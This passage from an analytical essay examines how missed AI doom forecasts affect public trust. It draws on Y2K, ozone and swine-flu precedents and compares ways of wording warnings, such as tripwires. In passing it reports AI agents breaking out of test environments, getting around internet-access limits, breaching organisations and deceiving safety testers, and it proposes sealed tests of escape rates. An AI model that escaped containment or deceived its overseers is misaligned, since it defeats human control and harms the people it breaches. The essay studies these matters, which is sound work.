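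Support for AI regulation would be a poor measure of trust in AI warnings. Jones says that 89% of the public supports regulation, and he supports it too, but he accuses company leaders of exaggeration. Someone who thinks OpenAI frightens people to raise money may want tighter rules for that reason.

### Does an earlier date persuade more people?

A forecaster might accept some risk to their credibility if naming an early year made people act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this idea in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from legal clerks to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth received no date. Everyone then said how worried they were about losing work to AI and whether they supported policies such as limits on automation,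 job retraining and a universal basic income.

Earlier dates generally did not increase worry or support for the policies, according to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

The university's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but elsewhere reports that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. The second claim fits the abstract better. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a disruption only two years away, but this is a guess, because they didn't test how credible people found each date. With several groups and several questions, one significant result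 could also be due to chance.

If the guess is right, people discount an early date when they first hear it. They then lose less trust when the date passes, but the forecaster also gains little by naming it. On this evidence, a forecaster who wants to persuade the public has little reason to prefer an early year to a late one.

However, the participants read one short text about jobs. A long story that ends in human extinction might affect them more, and so might a date that friends and newspapers repeat for months. A nearer date could also matter more to legislators, who must choose which problems to deal with before the next election, than to people answering an online questionnaire.

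Warnings of catastrophe can raise concern even without a date. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment with more than 10,000 people. Reading about future AI catastrophes made participants more worried about them, but they remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms, but it doesn't show whether participants trusted whoever was warning them.

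### Suspicion that has nothing to do with dates

Many critics would distrust AI warnings even if no forecaster had missed a date, because they suspect a commercial motive. Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", dramatic self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. He suspects companies want to raise money on the stock market, or to bring in rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be partly "a marketing strategy".

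When *AI 2027* came out, Marcus called work like it "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo hadn't yet pushed back his dates, so the delay can't have caused Marcus's distrust. A survey taken only after the revision might have counted Marcus among the people who had lost faith because of it.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the commercial explanation is plainly false. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in the answer, but some of his evidence is strong. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to promise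 OpenAI that he wouldn't criticise it.

Amodei's early statements make it very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products. They are weaker evidence about his choices now, since someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer regulations that suit his company. Even if Alexander is right about everyone's motives, suspicion can damage trust just as much when it is mistaken.

If people doubt AI warnings mainly because they suspect a profit motive, they should distrust company executives more than academics, and should believe an employee who gives up a fortune to speak. If missed dates are the main reason, they should mostly distrust the people who named those dates, whoever employs them. Alexander thinks Coxon gave up millions of dollars in shares, and the attention Coxon received fits the first explanation, but Jones dismissed him anyway.

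Wide disagreement among forecasters may also make people sceptical. Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times compares nine expert forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity, with a group including 89 superforecasters, which gave a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because the higher figure covers the period to 2200 and includes disasters with survivors, while the lower one covers only extinction by the end of this century.

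Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. But a participant in the thread about Open Philanthropy recalls that in 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, a huge underestimate. Véliz could reasonably reply that someone can misjudge spending and still be right about extinction. The press wrote much more about Kokotajlo's postponement than about that miss, perhaps because forecasts that catastrophe is unlikely don't make headlines. If so, the public will mostly hear about errors by forecasters who make frightening predictions.

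In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) blames the forecasters' tone, though he assumes they are sincere. He was writing the day after the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to 2027. He quotes a long, carefully qualified post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally, because of death, enslavement or wider damage. Wennerberg says that most people who believed this would be out of their minds with fear, so a calm explanation makes listeners doubt that the speaker means it.

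His evidence is mostly personal. At a left-wing technology critic's book event, he asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. That audience is not typical of the public. But if he is right, the careful wording that protects forecasters when a year passes uneventfully could also make them less convincing beforehand.

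### How to measure the damage

None of these surveys or experiments measured the same people's trust in AI forecasters before and after a date moved. Researchers could still do this for the 2027 date if they recruit participants by early that year.

They would ask a representative sample how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how much they trust the AI Futures Project, AI companies and AI scientists in general, and which policies they support. They would then tell a randomly chosen half about the forecast for 2027, including its probability and its condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and remind them of it during that year. In early 2028, they would repeat the questions and ask both groups what they thought the forecasters had claimed.

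Because both halves would see the same AI news in 2027, a larger fall in trust among people who knew about the forecast would probably be due to the failed forecast. A similar fall in both halves would suggest another cause, such as growing suspicion of the companies. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the same study would measure how much a correct forecast increases trust.

The study would not have to be very large. The cry-wolf effect in the online game with ten seasons was about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 people in each half at the end, or about 1,120 in total at the start if 30% dropped out. They would also need a separate sample of legislators and their advisers, whose trust matters more to AI policy and could change for different reasons.

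A cheaper first step would be to contact Menon and Zhang's participants again. In March 2024, one of their groups read that AI would threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026. Many will have forgotten the prediction, but the researchers could remind them of it and ask how much they would trust the next date the same experts give.

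## How can a successful warning be told from a false alarm?

If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027 and the year passes quietly, some people surveyed in early 2028 will say the warning was false, and others will say it worked. Arthur (2000) turns this kind of dispute into a parable in *The last word on Y2K*. Just before the year 1000, people in Hamelin hear that the new century will bring rats, and a few rats turn up in the town hall basement and the stables. The town hires rat preventers at great expense. When no rats appear at the turn of the century, the town leaders complain that the money was spent on rats that never existed.

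If a town hires rat preventers and no rats appear, that doesn't settle whether the preventers were needed, because both those who believed the warning and those who doubted it expected no rats. Better evidence would come from a neighbouring town that hired nobody, or from a count of the rats the preventers caught.

### Two paradoxes with similar names

People often call this problem the prevention paradox, but the term originally referred to a different idea. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it in *Strategy of prevention* (1981) for measures that bring large benefits to a population but offer little to each participant. Suppose ten million people wear seat belts, and the belts save 1,000 lives a year. Each wearer has only a one in 10,000 chance of benefiting that year, so many may decide not to bother, even if they judge the danger correctly.

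In the preparedness paradox, people see that little harm occurred and wrongly conclude that there was never much to fear, when their precautions prevented the harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people confused this idea with Rose's prevention paradox. *The prevention paradox* (Munshi, 2020) defines the term much as Rose did, but applies it to Germany, where competent early handling of the virus had made the restrictions look unnecessary. Christian Drosten, a virologist who advised the German government, told The Guardian that many Germans saw him as the evil man crippling the economy.

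The preparedness paradox is a good defence of a warning only if there is evidence that the precautions worked. Without that evidence, any failed prophet could use it, as Dorothy Martin did to explain why the flood she predicted for 1954 never came.

### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s, many people expected payrolls, power stations and lifts to fail when 1999 ended. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the United States had spent about $100 billion preparing for the problem, known as Y2K. Worldwide estimates run as high as $500 billion.

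Hardly anything serious went wrong in the Y2K changeover. By Sunday 2 January, federal officials were calling it "a major managerial accomplishment" that was well worth the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). They said this before many of the least prepared firms had switched on their computers, and they warned that small businesses might have trouble when they reopened on Monday.

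Some systems did fail. The Senate committee lists late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards, problems with emergency telephone lines in several places and a degraded spy satellite. One of the worst failures was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where software used to screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome produced 150 wrong results. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that women at high risk were told they were at low risk. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. A hospital executive said in The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* that the software had mishandled the mother's age.

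These failures show that the bug was real and could hurt people, but not that it could have brought down a national economy. Part of the fear was about microchips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests late in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. If those tests measured how many chips had the fault before any repairs, then repairs can't explain the difference, and the forecast for chips was far too high.

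### Italy, small firms and the people who spent little

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is what happened to the countries, firms and schools that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. In November, the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Yet Europe had no serious computer failures, and small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened with few problems.

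People could have checked Quiggin's second argument before 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some of their software was already handling dates in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, but nobody reported a critical system failing that year. If there had been ten critical failures to come, each with a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about 1%. With three to come, it would have been 27%. The lack of reported failures was therefore strong evidence against widespread collapse, but weaker evidence against a few serious failures.

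He thought most organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and fixed the others when they failed. That approach works only if someone notices the failure, and in the Sheffield case the wrong results went unnoticed for four months. People will notice when a payroll program crashes, but they may miss a wrong number that looks plausible.

Defenders of the spending reply that Italy and other late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, reports that repairing business software cost $1–2 per line of code in 1996, but that automated tools later cut this to a few cents. If the price fell from $1.50 to 3 cents, late starters could do the same work for a fiftieth of the cost. That could explain much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, which scored 318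 and 2 on the Center's index of spending per automated system. Late starters could also skip testing equipment that others had already found safe.

The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign branches, that many countries did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and that some set their computers' clocks back. These explanations are plausible, but the committee offered them after it was surprised by how little disruption there was abroad. If it had understood beforehand how well the late starters were protected, it should have expected little disruption.

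Quiggin finds the reply inconsistent with the original warning, because Italy couldn't have borrowed its safety from the United States if that safety had depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't copy Italy. That is a good question for any one country, though not every country can wait for someone else to develop the tools. The Center answers that the early starters depended too heavily on computers to risk waiting.

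In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin restates his case, and several programmers object in the comments. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients. Quiggin agrees that repairs to such systems were worthwhile. He is complaining about places like a government body whose board he sat on, which mainly produced reports but was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

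The two sides therefore agree that repairing critical systems probably prevented real harm, and that the predictions about chips and unprepared countries were mostly wrong. Nobody can say how much harm was prevented, because governments never seriously evaluated the repairs. They could have asked organisations to run unrepaired copies of their software with the date set forward and record what broke. Programmers already moved dates forward in their own tests, so much of this evidence must have existed, but no one seems to have collected it.

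### Ozone: measuring the harm that didn't happen

The evidence for a successful warning is much stronger for the ozone hole than for Y2K. Yet in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talk about the ozone hole, and suggested that it had never been worth worrying about.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end it.

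Scientists could measure each step between the gases and the damage. Aircraft measurements inside the ozone hole in 1987 showed that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. After the cuts, chlorine from these gases peaked in the 1990s and then slowly fell. Scientists could also detect when someone broke the rules. In 2018 researchers reported that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the extra gas to eastern China.

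Researchers have to use a computer model to estimate what would have happened if people had kept using CFCs, because there is no unprepared group to compare with. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. The exact figure depends on how fast CFC use would have grown, but observations support the chemistry behind the simulation. The ozone hole, which early models had not predicted, also showed that the damage had already begun.

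### Swine flu: an epidemic that never came

In early 1976, an influenza virus related to pig viruses infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and clinics gave the vaccine to more than 40 million people that autumn.

The virus never spread widely outside the base. Vaccination doesn't explain this, because it began only in October, after about eight months in which the virus could have spread through an unvaccinated population. Other countries, most of which had no comparable campaign, had no swine flu epidemic either. The warning was a false alarm, and the response did some harm. The government suspended the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.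 Later estimates put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Preparing for an epidemic may still have been reasonable, since even a small chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify making a vaccine. Vaccinating people before the virus had spread is harder to defend. Some experts had recommended stockpiling the vaccine and waiting for new outbreaks, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

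### What would separate the two explanations?

Comparing outcomes with those of people who took no precautions gives strong evidence when those people were unprotected. Americans were unprotected from swine flu in the summer of 1976, but Italians facing the Y2K bug in 1999 may have benefited from American software tools. Such spillovers are common, so anyone making the comparison needs evidence of what the unprepared group did and what help it received from others.

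A measured causal chain can make up for a missing comparison group, as it did with ozone, but only if it extends to the harm itself. Finding a date fault in a program is an early link in that chain. To show that the repair prevented a disaster, someone must also establish that the program would have failed, that staff wouldn't have caught the error, and that the consequences would have spread.

Small failures are useful evidence of a danger, but people can easily misjudge how common they are. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no Y2K incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. In its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the committee had already complained that the hardest part was sorting fact from fiction. Companies had reason to hide problems, and rumours exaggerated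 them. Computers also fail every day, so a list of faults from January 2000 means little without a list from an ordinary January.

The best protection against after-the-fact explanations is to record in advance a forecast of what will happen both with and without precautions. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few, if any, serious disruptions. Quiggin published a sceptical article, "Y2K bug may never bite", the same month. Both could therefore claim that a quiet New Year proved them right. Taskforce 2000's travel advice was more informative because it concerned supposedly unprepared places, where believers and sceptics expected different results.

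John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, said the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done anything more after early 1998. But nobody was proposing to do nothing. The fairer comparison was with Quiggin's cheaper plan, and Koskinen's forecast was of little use for that.

### Withheld models and paused training

AI companies have taken precautions that raise the same question. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published a copy of similar size in August.

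After the November release, anyone could use the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had considered risky to publish. No widespread harm followed, so the delay probably hadn't been preventing it. The delay might have given people time to prepare, but showing that they used this time to prevent serious misuse would require evidence of failed attempts. OpenAI had said only that misuse might happen and gave no probability, so the warning counts as a false alarm but not as a badly calibrated forecast.

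In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company wanted defenders to be able to repair important programs before attackers had a similar tool. This warning is easier to test than the one about GPT-2 because outside experts can check whether each flaw was real, whether an attacker could have used it, and when the program's developers repaired it.

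Comparing attacks on participants with attacks on everyone else could mislead, for the same reason as in Italy. When a participant repairs a widely used program, millions of nonparticipants also receive the update. If they suffer few attacks, the warning may have been false or the repairs may have protected them. Once attackers have models as capable as Mythos, researchers should compare updated computers with similar ones still running the old software. They should also count only flaws that matter in practice, or they could repeat the mistake of checking microwave ovens.

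The training pauses of 2026 followed actual failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and announced a broader pause in September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

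Warnings that AI agents might escape their restrictions had therefore come true before the pauses began. To investigate whether the pauses prevented anything worse, the companies could run the same agents many times in a sealed imitation of the internet, first with the old safeguards and then with the new ones. If the agents escaped in 20 of 1,000 runs with the old safeguards and in none of 1,000 with the new ones, that would be good evidence that the new safeguards helped. It would not show that the system was safe, because the true escape rate with the new safeguards could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The agents might also behave differently if they realised that the internet was fake.

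### What would a quiet 2027 show after a slowdown?

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast for 2027 conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but they call for a slowdown in the same November post. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. If governments and companies take this advice, nobody will be able to test the forecast directly.

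Suppose a listener considers two views equally likely. On the fast view, a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down. On the slow view, the chance is 10%. The table shows the listener's belief in the fast view if 2027 ends without such an AI.

| What happened to development in 2027 | Chance of arrival on the fast view | Chance of arrival on the slow view | Belief in the fast view afterwards |
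|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| A partial slowdown | 40% | 5% | 39% |
| A complete stop from January | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A complete stop in AI development shouldn't, by itself, change what the listener believes about the danger. Critics couldn't fairly call the forecast a false alarm, and the forecasters couldn't claim that the stop had saved anyone. But the reasons for the stop might be informative. If companies stopped because their models had started deceiving safety testers, that discovery would be evidence about the danger, whereas voters' anger about electricity prices would not be.

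Researchers could test the most advanced of the paused systems under strict containment and check whether it behaves as the warning predicted. A company or country that refused to stop would also provide a comparison, though perhaps a poor one if it had weaker models or if others shared their safety methods with it.

### When "absent a slowdown" becomes an excuse

A forecast can legitimately include a condition, and Lifland and colleagues stated theirs in advance. The condition becomes an excuse if the forecaster decides what counts as a slowdown only after the miss, since almost any year will include a delayed product, a new regulation or a company that stops training for two weeks that could be called one. Lifland and colleagues knew about the pauses of August and September 2026 when they published in November, so those pauses can't excuse a miss in 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic in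 October also suggest that a partial pause of a few weeks may make little difference to the overall pace.

A slowdown explains a missed prediction only if it was large enough to account for the delay. One of the group's extrapolations gave September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If every leading company stopped work for three months, that date should move to about December 2027. It should move less if the companies stopped only their largest training runs and kept improving their methods. A forecaster who cited a three-month pause to explain a delay until 2030 would be using the pause as an excuse.

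If a pause begins in October 2027, readers can still use the preceding nine months of evidence to check whether AI was speeding up research by roughly as much as the forecasters expected. If progress had already fallen far behind, the pause can't explain the shortfall. A chip shortage wouldn't meet the condition either, since nobody would have chosen it.

Forecasters could prevent most of these disputes by agreeing on a definition with a critic before the year begins. They might count a slowdown as substantial only if all the leading companies stopped their largest training runs for at least three months. They might also name an outsider to decide whether this had happened. A rule based on public announcements would be easier to apply but would miss secret training.

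Forecasters could also say how likely they think a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at 20%, and the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall probability is 0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 58%. Readers can score that forecast whatever governments and companies do. They could also see if a forecaster gave a slowdown almost no chance in January, then blamed one for a missed prediction in December.

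## How can one warn about AI without a deadline, and what is lost?

Agreeing on what counts as a slowdown removes one excuse for a missed date. Forecasters can also word a warning so that less depends on the date. They would then lose less credibility after an uneventful year, but their audience may find the warning harder to act on or check.

### One warning in five forms

The prediction "superintelligence will kill us in 2027" is stated with certainty and without conditions, and it is plainly false if people are alive on 1 January 2028. Here are five other ways to put it, with invented numbers.

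| Form | The warning rewritten | What an uneventful 2027 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | "There is a 10% chance that superintelligence will have killed us by the end of 2027." | Weak evidence against the forecaster, who thought this outcome 90% likely |
| Range of dates | "There is an 80% chance that superintelligence will kill us between 2027 and 2040." | Very little, since thirteen of the fourteen years remain |
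| Trigger | "If an AI can replace a company's human researchers, the company must stop training stronger AI until outside testers confirm that people can control it. Otherwise superintelligence could kill us." | Nothing, if no AI could replace the researchers. If one could and the company carried on without harm, the warning looks less convincing |
| Date to act by | "Governments must be able to halt AI training by the end of 2027, because superintelligence could kill us at any time after that." | Nothing about the danger, which the forecaster expected later. What matters is whether governments can now halt training |
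| Outcome without timing | "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill us." | Nothing, if nobody built superintelligence. If someone did and people survived, the claim is probably false |

These versions make different claims. A forecaster who is almost sure of 2027 should say so, because stating a 10% probability to protect a reputation would mislead people deciding how much to prepare.

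A quiet 2027 wouldn't discredit the range, because the range assigns so little probability to any one year. If the forecaster spreads the 80% evenly, each year gets about 5.7 percentage points. If 2027 then passes without the event, the forecaster's probability for the remaining years is still 79%.

### Probabilities and ranges

The L.A. Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade", which is a probability by a date. People who hear a probability have to work out for themselves which precautions it justifies. Hubinger made that harder than necessary, because "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%, which call for very different precautions. If humanity survives to 2036, an estimate of 11% will look reasonable and one of 90% will look foolish, but his statement is consistent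 with both.

Even an exact probability is of little use if listeners round it to 0% or 100%. In mid-2025, a writer whom commenters call Val published a forum post titled *Consider chilling out in 2028*. Val argued in the comments that most people can treat a 10% chance of doom only as "It's not going to happen" or "It's guaranteed to happen". Val gave no data for this, and people in the weather experiments did distinguish between higher and lower probabilities.

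Someone who gives a range of dates is asking people to prepare for an early arrival, but not only for that. *The Problem*, an August 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a loose range. MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Nothing that happens before 2045 could count against this, and even then it would be hard to say how wrong MIRI had been, because it put no number on "moderately surprised". Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder, from January 2027 to April 2030, is much easier to check.

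People who repeat a forecast range also tend to drop its later years. In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how headlines turned this into a 12-year deadline to avoid catastrophe. Journalists had kept only the first year of the range and treated the date of reaching a temperature as the date of a disaster. An AI forecaster who gives a range of 2027 to 2040 should expect others to report only 2027.

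### Tripwires

A trigger-based warning names a development to watch for instead of a date. The most widely discussed version is the if-then commitment, in which a company or regulator commits to certain protections for any AI model with a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged AI companies to adopt it, explains it in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the dangerous capability a tripwire.

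His main example is an AI that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company could release this model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

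People can support this rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year will expect the protections to be required soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. If 2027 ends and no model has reached the tripwire, nobody has raised a false alarm.

Companies still need dates for planning. Karnofsky suggests that a company estimate how many years away the tripwire is and hire enough people to have the protections ready by then. That estimate can be wrong too, but the company can correct it without the publicity that a revised doomsday forecast gets.

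It is hard to know when a model has reached a tripwire. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask determined novices to make and release a weapon, some with the AI's help and some without. They could instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They could also have a human expert play a future AI, to find out where advice helps most. Most testers use much cheaper tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. An AI that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be a poor guide in a laboratory. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it memorised similar questions during training.

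Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the company has to act when tests suggest the capability is fairly near. A wider buffer means fewer misses and more false alarms, the same trade-off tornado forecasters face. The false alarms could be frequent if Naam is right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and so exaggerate what AI can do in messier real work.

A trigger can also turn out to be ambiguous just when it starts to matter. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. The company reaches it when AI has accelerated its work so much that a single year brings as much progress as two did before. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its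 AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who concluded after reading METR's November report that the company had already crossed it.

Whether she is right depends on what the line measures. If it measures the overall pace of progress, METR's central estimate of a doubling is roughly on the line, with a wide margin of error. If it measures only the speed-up caused by AI, the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from the same report falls short. Outsiders can't settle this from the redacted report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. That should help, though the company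 could presumably withdraw the access.

People may also reach a trigger and carry on. *Retroactive if-then commitments* lists triggers someone might have chosen in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to have the goals its developers want. It argues that AI models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause as if they had promised to. Such triggers are easy to pick with hindsight, and no company had agreed to these. But people get used to each new capability, so a trigger that seemed alarming in 2020 may seem ordinary by the time a model reaches it. Writing the trigger down helps only if the company can't change it when it becomes inconvenient.

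Even a company that intends to obey a trigger might be unable to stop in time. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* backs an international treaty with such triggers, but one objection in the discussion of it is that countries would race to the brink and then have to hope they could stop. Christiano (2026) has a similar worry in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later when they need to.

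A trigger-based warning loses credibility if a company passes the trigger without taking the precautions and no harm follows. One such case could be luck, so critics would need several before they could fairly call the trigger too strict.

### A date to act by

Christiano's advice to slow down now is also a warning that sets a date for action. He thinks AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, so people have to act before then. How much earlier depends on how long the precautions take. For example, if a disaster could happen as early as January 2028 and governments need nine months to set up inspections, they have to start by April 2027.

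An uneventful year can't refute a warning that people must start work by a certain date if the forecaster didn't expect the disaster before that date. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people could have started later with the same result, and good evidence of that is rare.

A warning with a deadline creates a problem for campaigners when the date passes and people haven't done enough. In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". After the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next. Campaigners in this position have no good answer. If they say it is too late, people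 will see less point in acting, and if they set a new deadline, people will have a reason to ignore that one as well.

Asayama and colleagues expect politicians to respond to a climate deadline by stretching it. A government could allow temperatures to pass the limit for a while, as long as they fall again later. It could also support solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and put off cutting emissions. The researchers also fear that governments could use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian rule. They think countdowns mostly reach people who are already worried and alienate the rest. They also warn of a cry-wolf effect. The damage from climate change is likely to be intermittent and gradual, so if people expect a sudden catastrophe in 2030 and don't see one, they may become cynical about climate science.

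Their article is a commentary, so its cry-wolf effect is a prediction, not a finding. They concede that a deadline may add urgency and cite as evidence the youth climate movement that grew after the 2018 report, but the report might have set off the protests without the 12-year slogan. A blog reply, *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?* (2019), points out that climate politics is already organized around a temperature target and asks why anyone should go against this. The objection is fair, because anyone who knows the target and the rate of warming can work out a date.

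These objections don't all apply equally to AI. A cliff edge is a misleading picture of climate change, but people who fear an AI takeover believe there is a point after which humans could not regain control. But stretching the deadline would be just as tempting. A company that had promised to secure its models by the end of 2027 could declare weaker security good enough.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's experiment on job losses is of limited help here, because they varied when the disruption would arrive, not when people had to act. A deadline for a specific task might work better, because people would know what to do.

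### Sure of the outcome but not the date

An engineer can be sure that a neglected bridge will collapse but not know the year. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this sort of claim about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares makes a slightly softer claim in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He contrasts this with what he calls the mainstream view among AI researchers, that rushing to build superintelligence brings at least a 10% chance of extinction.

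The advice that follows, that nobody should build it, doesn't depend on a date, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't count against it. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", a joke that would have been hard to make if they had predicted the end for 2026.

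The central claim is very hard to refute safely. One commenter on Val's post compared waiting for a harmless superintelligence with "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The words "anything like current techniques" also leave a possible loophole. If someone did build a superintelligence and people survived, the claim's defenders could say that the techniques had been different. They could close the loophole by stating now which changes in method would count as different.

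Critics can still examine the steps of the argument. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that a superintelligence may be possible but doubts that it could kill nearly everyone in the foreseeable future. He argues that it would have to move enormous amounts of material around the world to build a machine civilisation, and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Kaveh is criticising *AI 2027*, but if he is right, the undated claim is weaker too. His argument is strongest against a fast, secret attack, because an AI that people had willingly put in charge of factories and armies over many years would face fewer of these obstacles.

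Events can also support or weaken individual steps. Yudkowsky and colleagues point to the OpenAI agents that broke loose in 2026, but how far this favours them over their critics depends on what each side had expected. If both sides had published probabilities in 2025, that would have settled the question.

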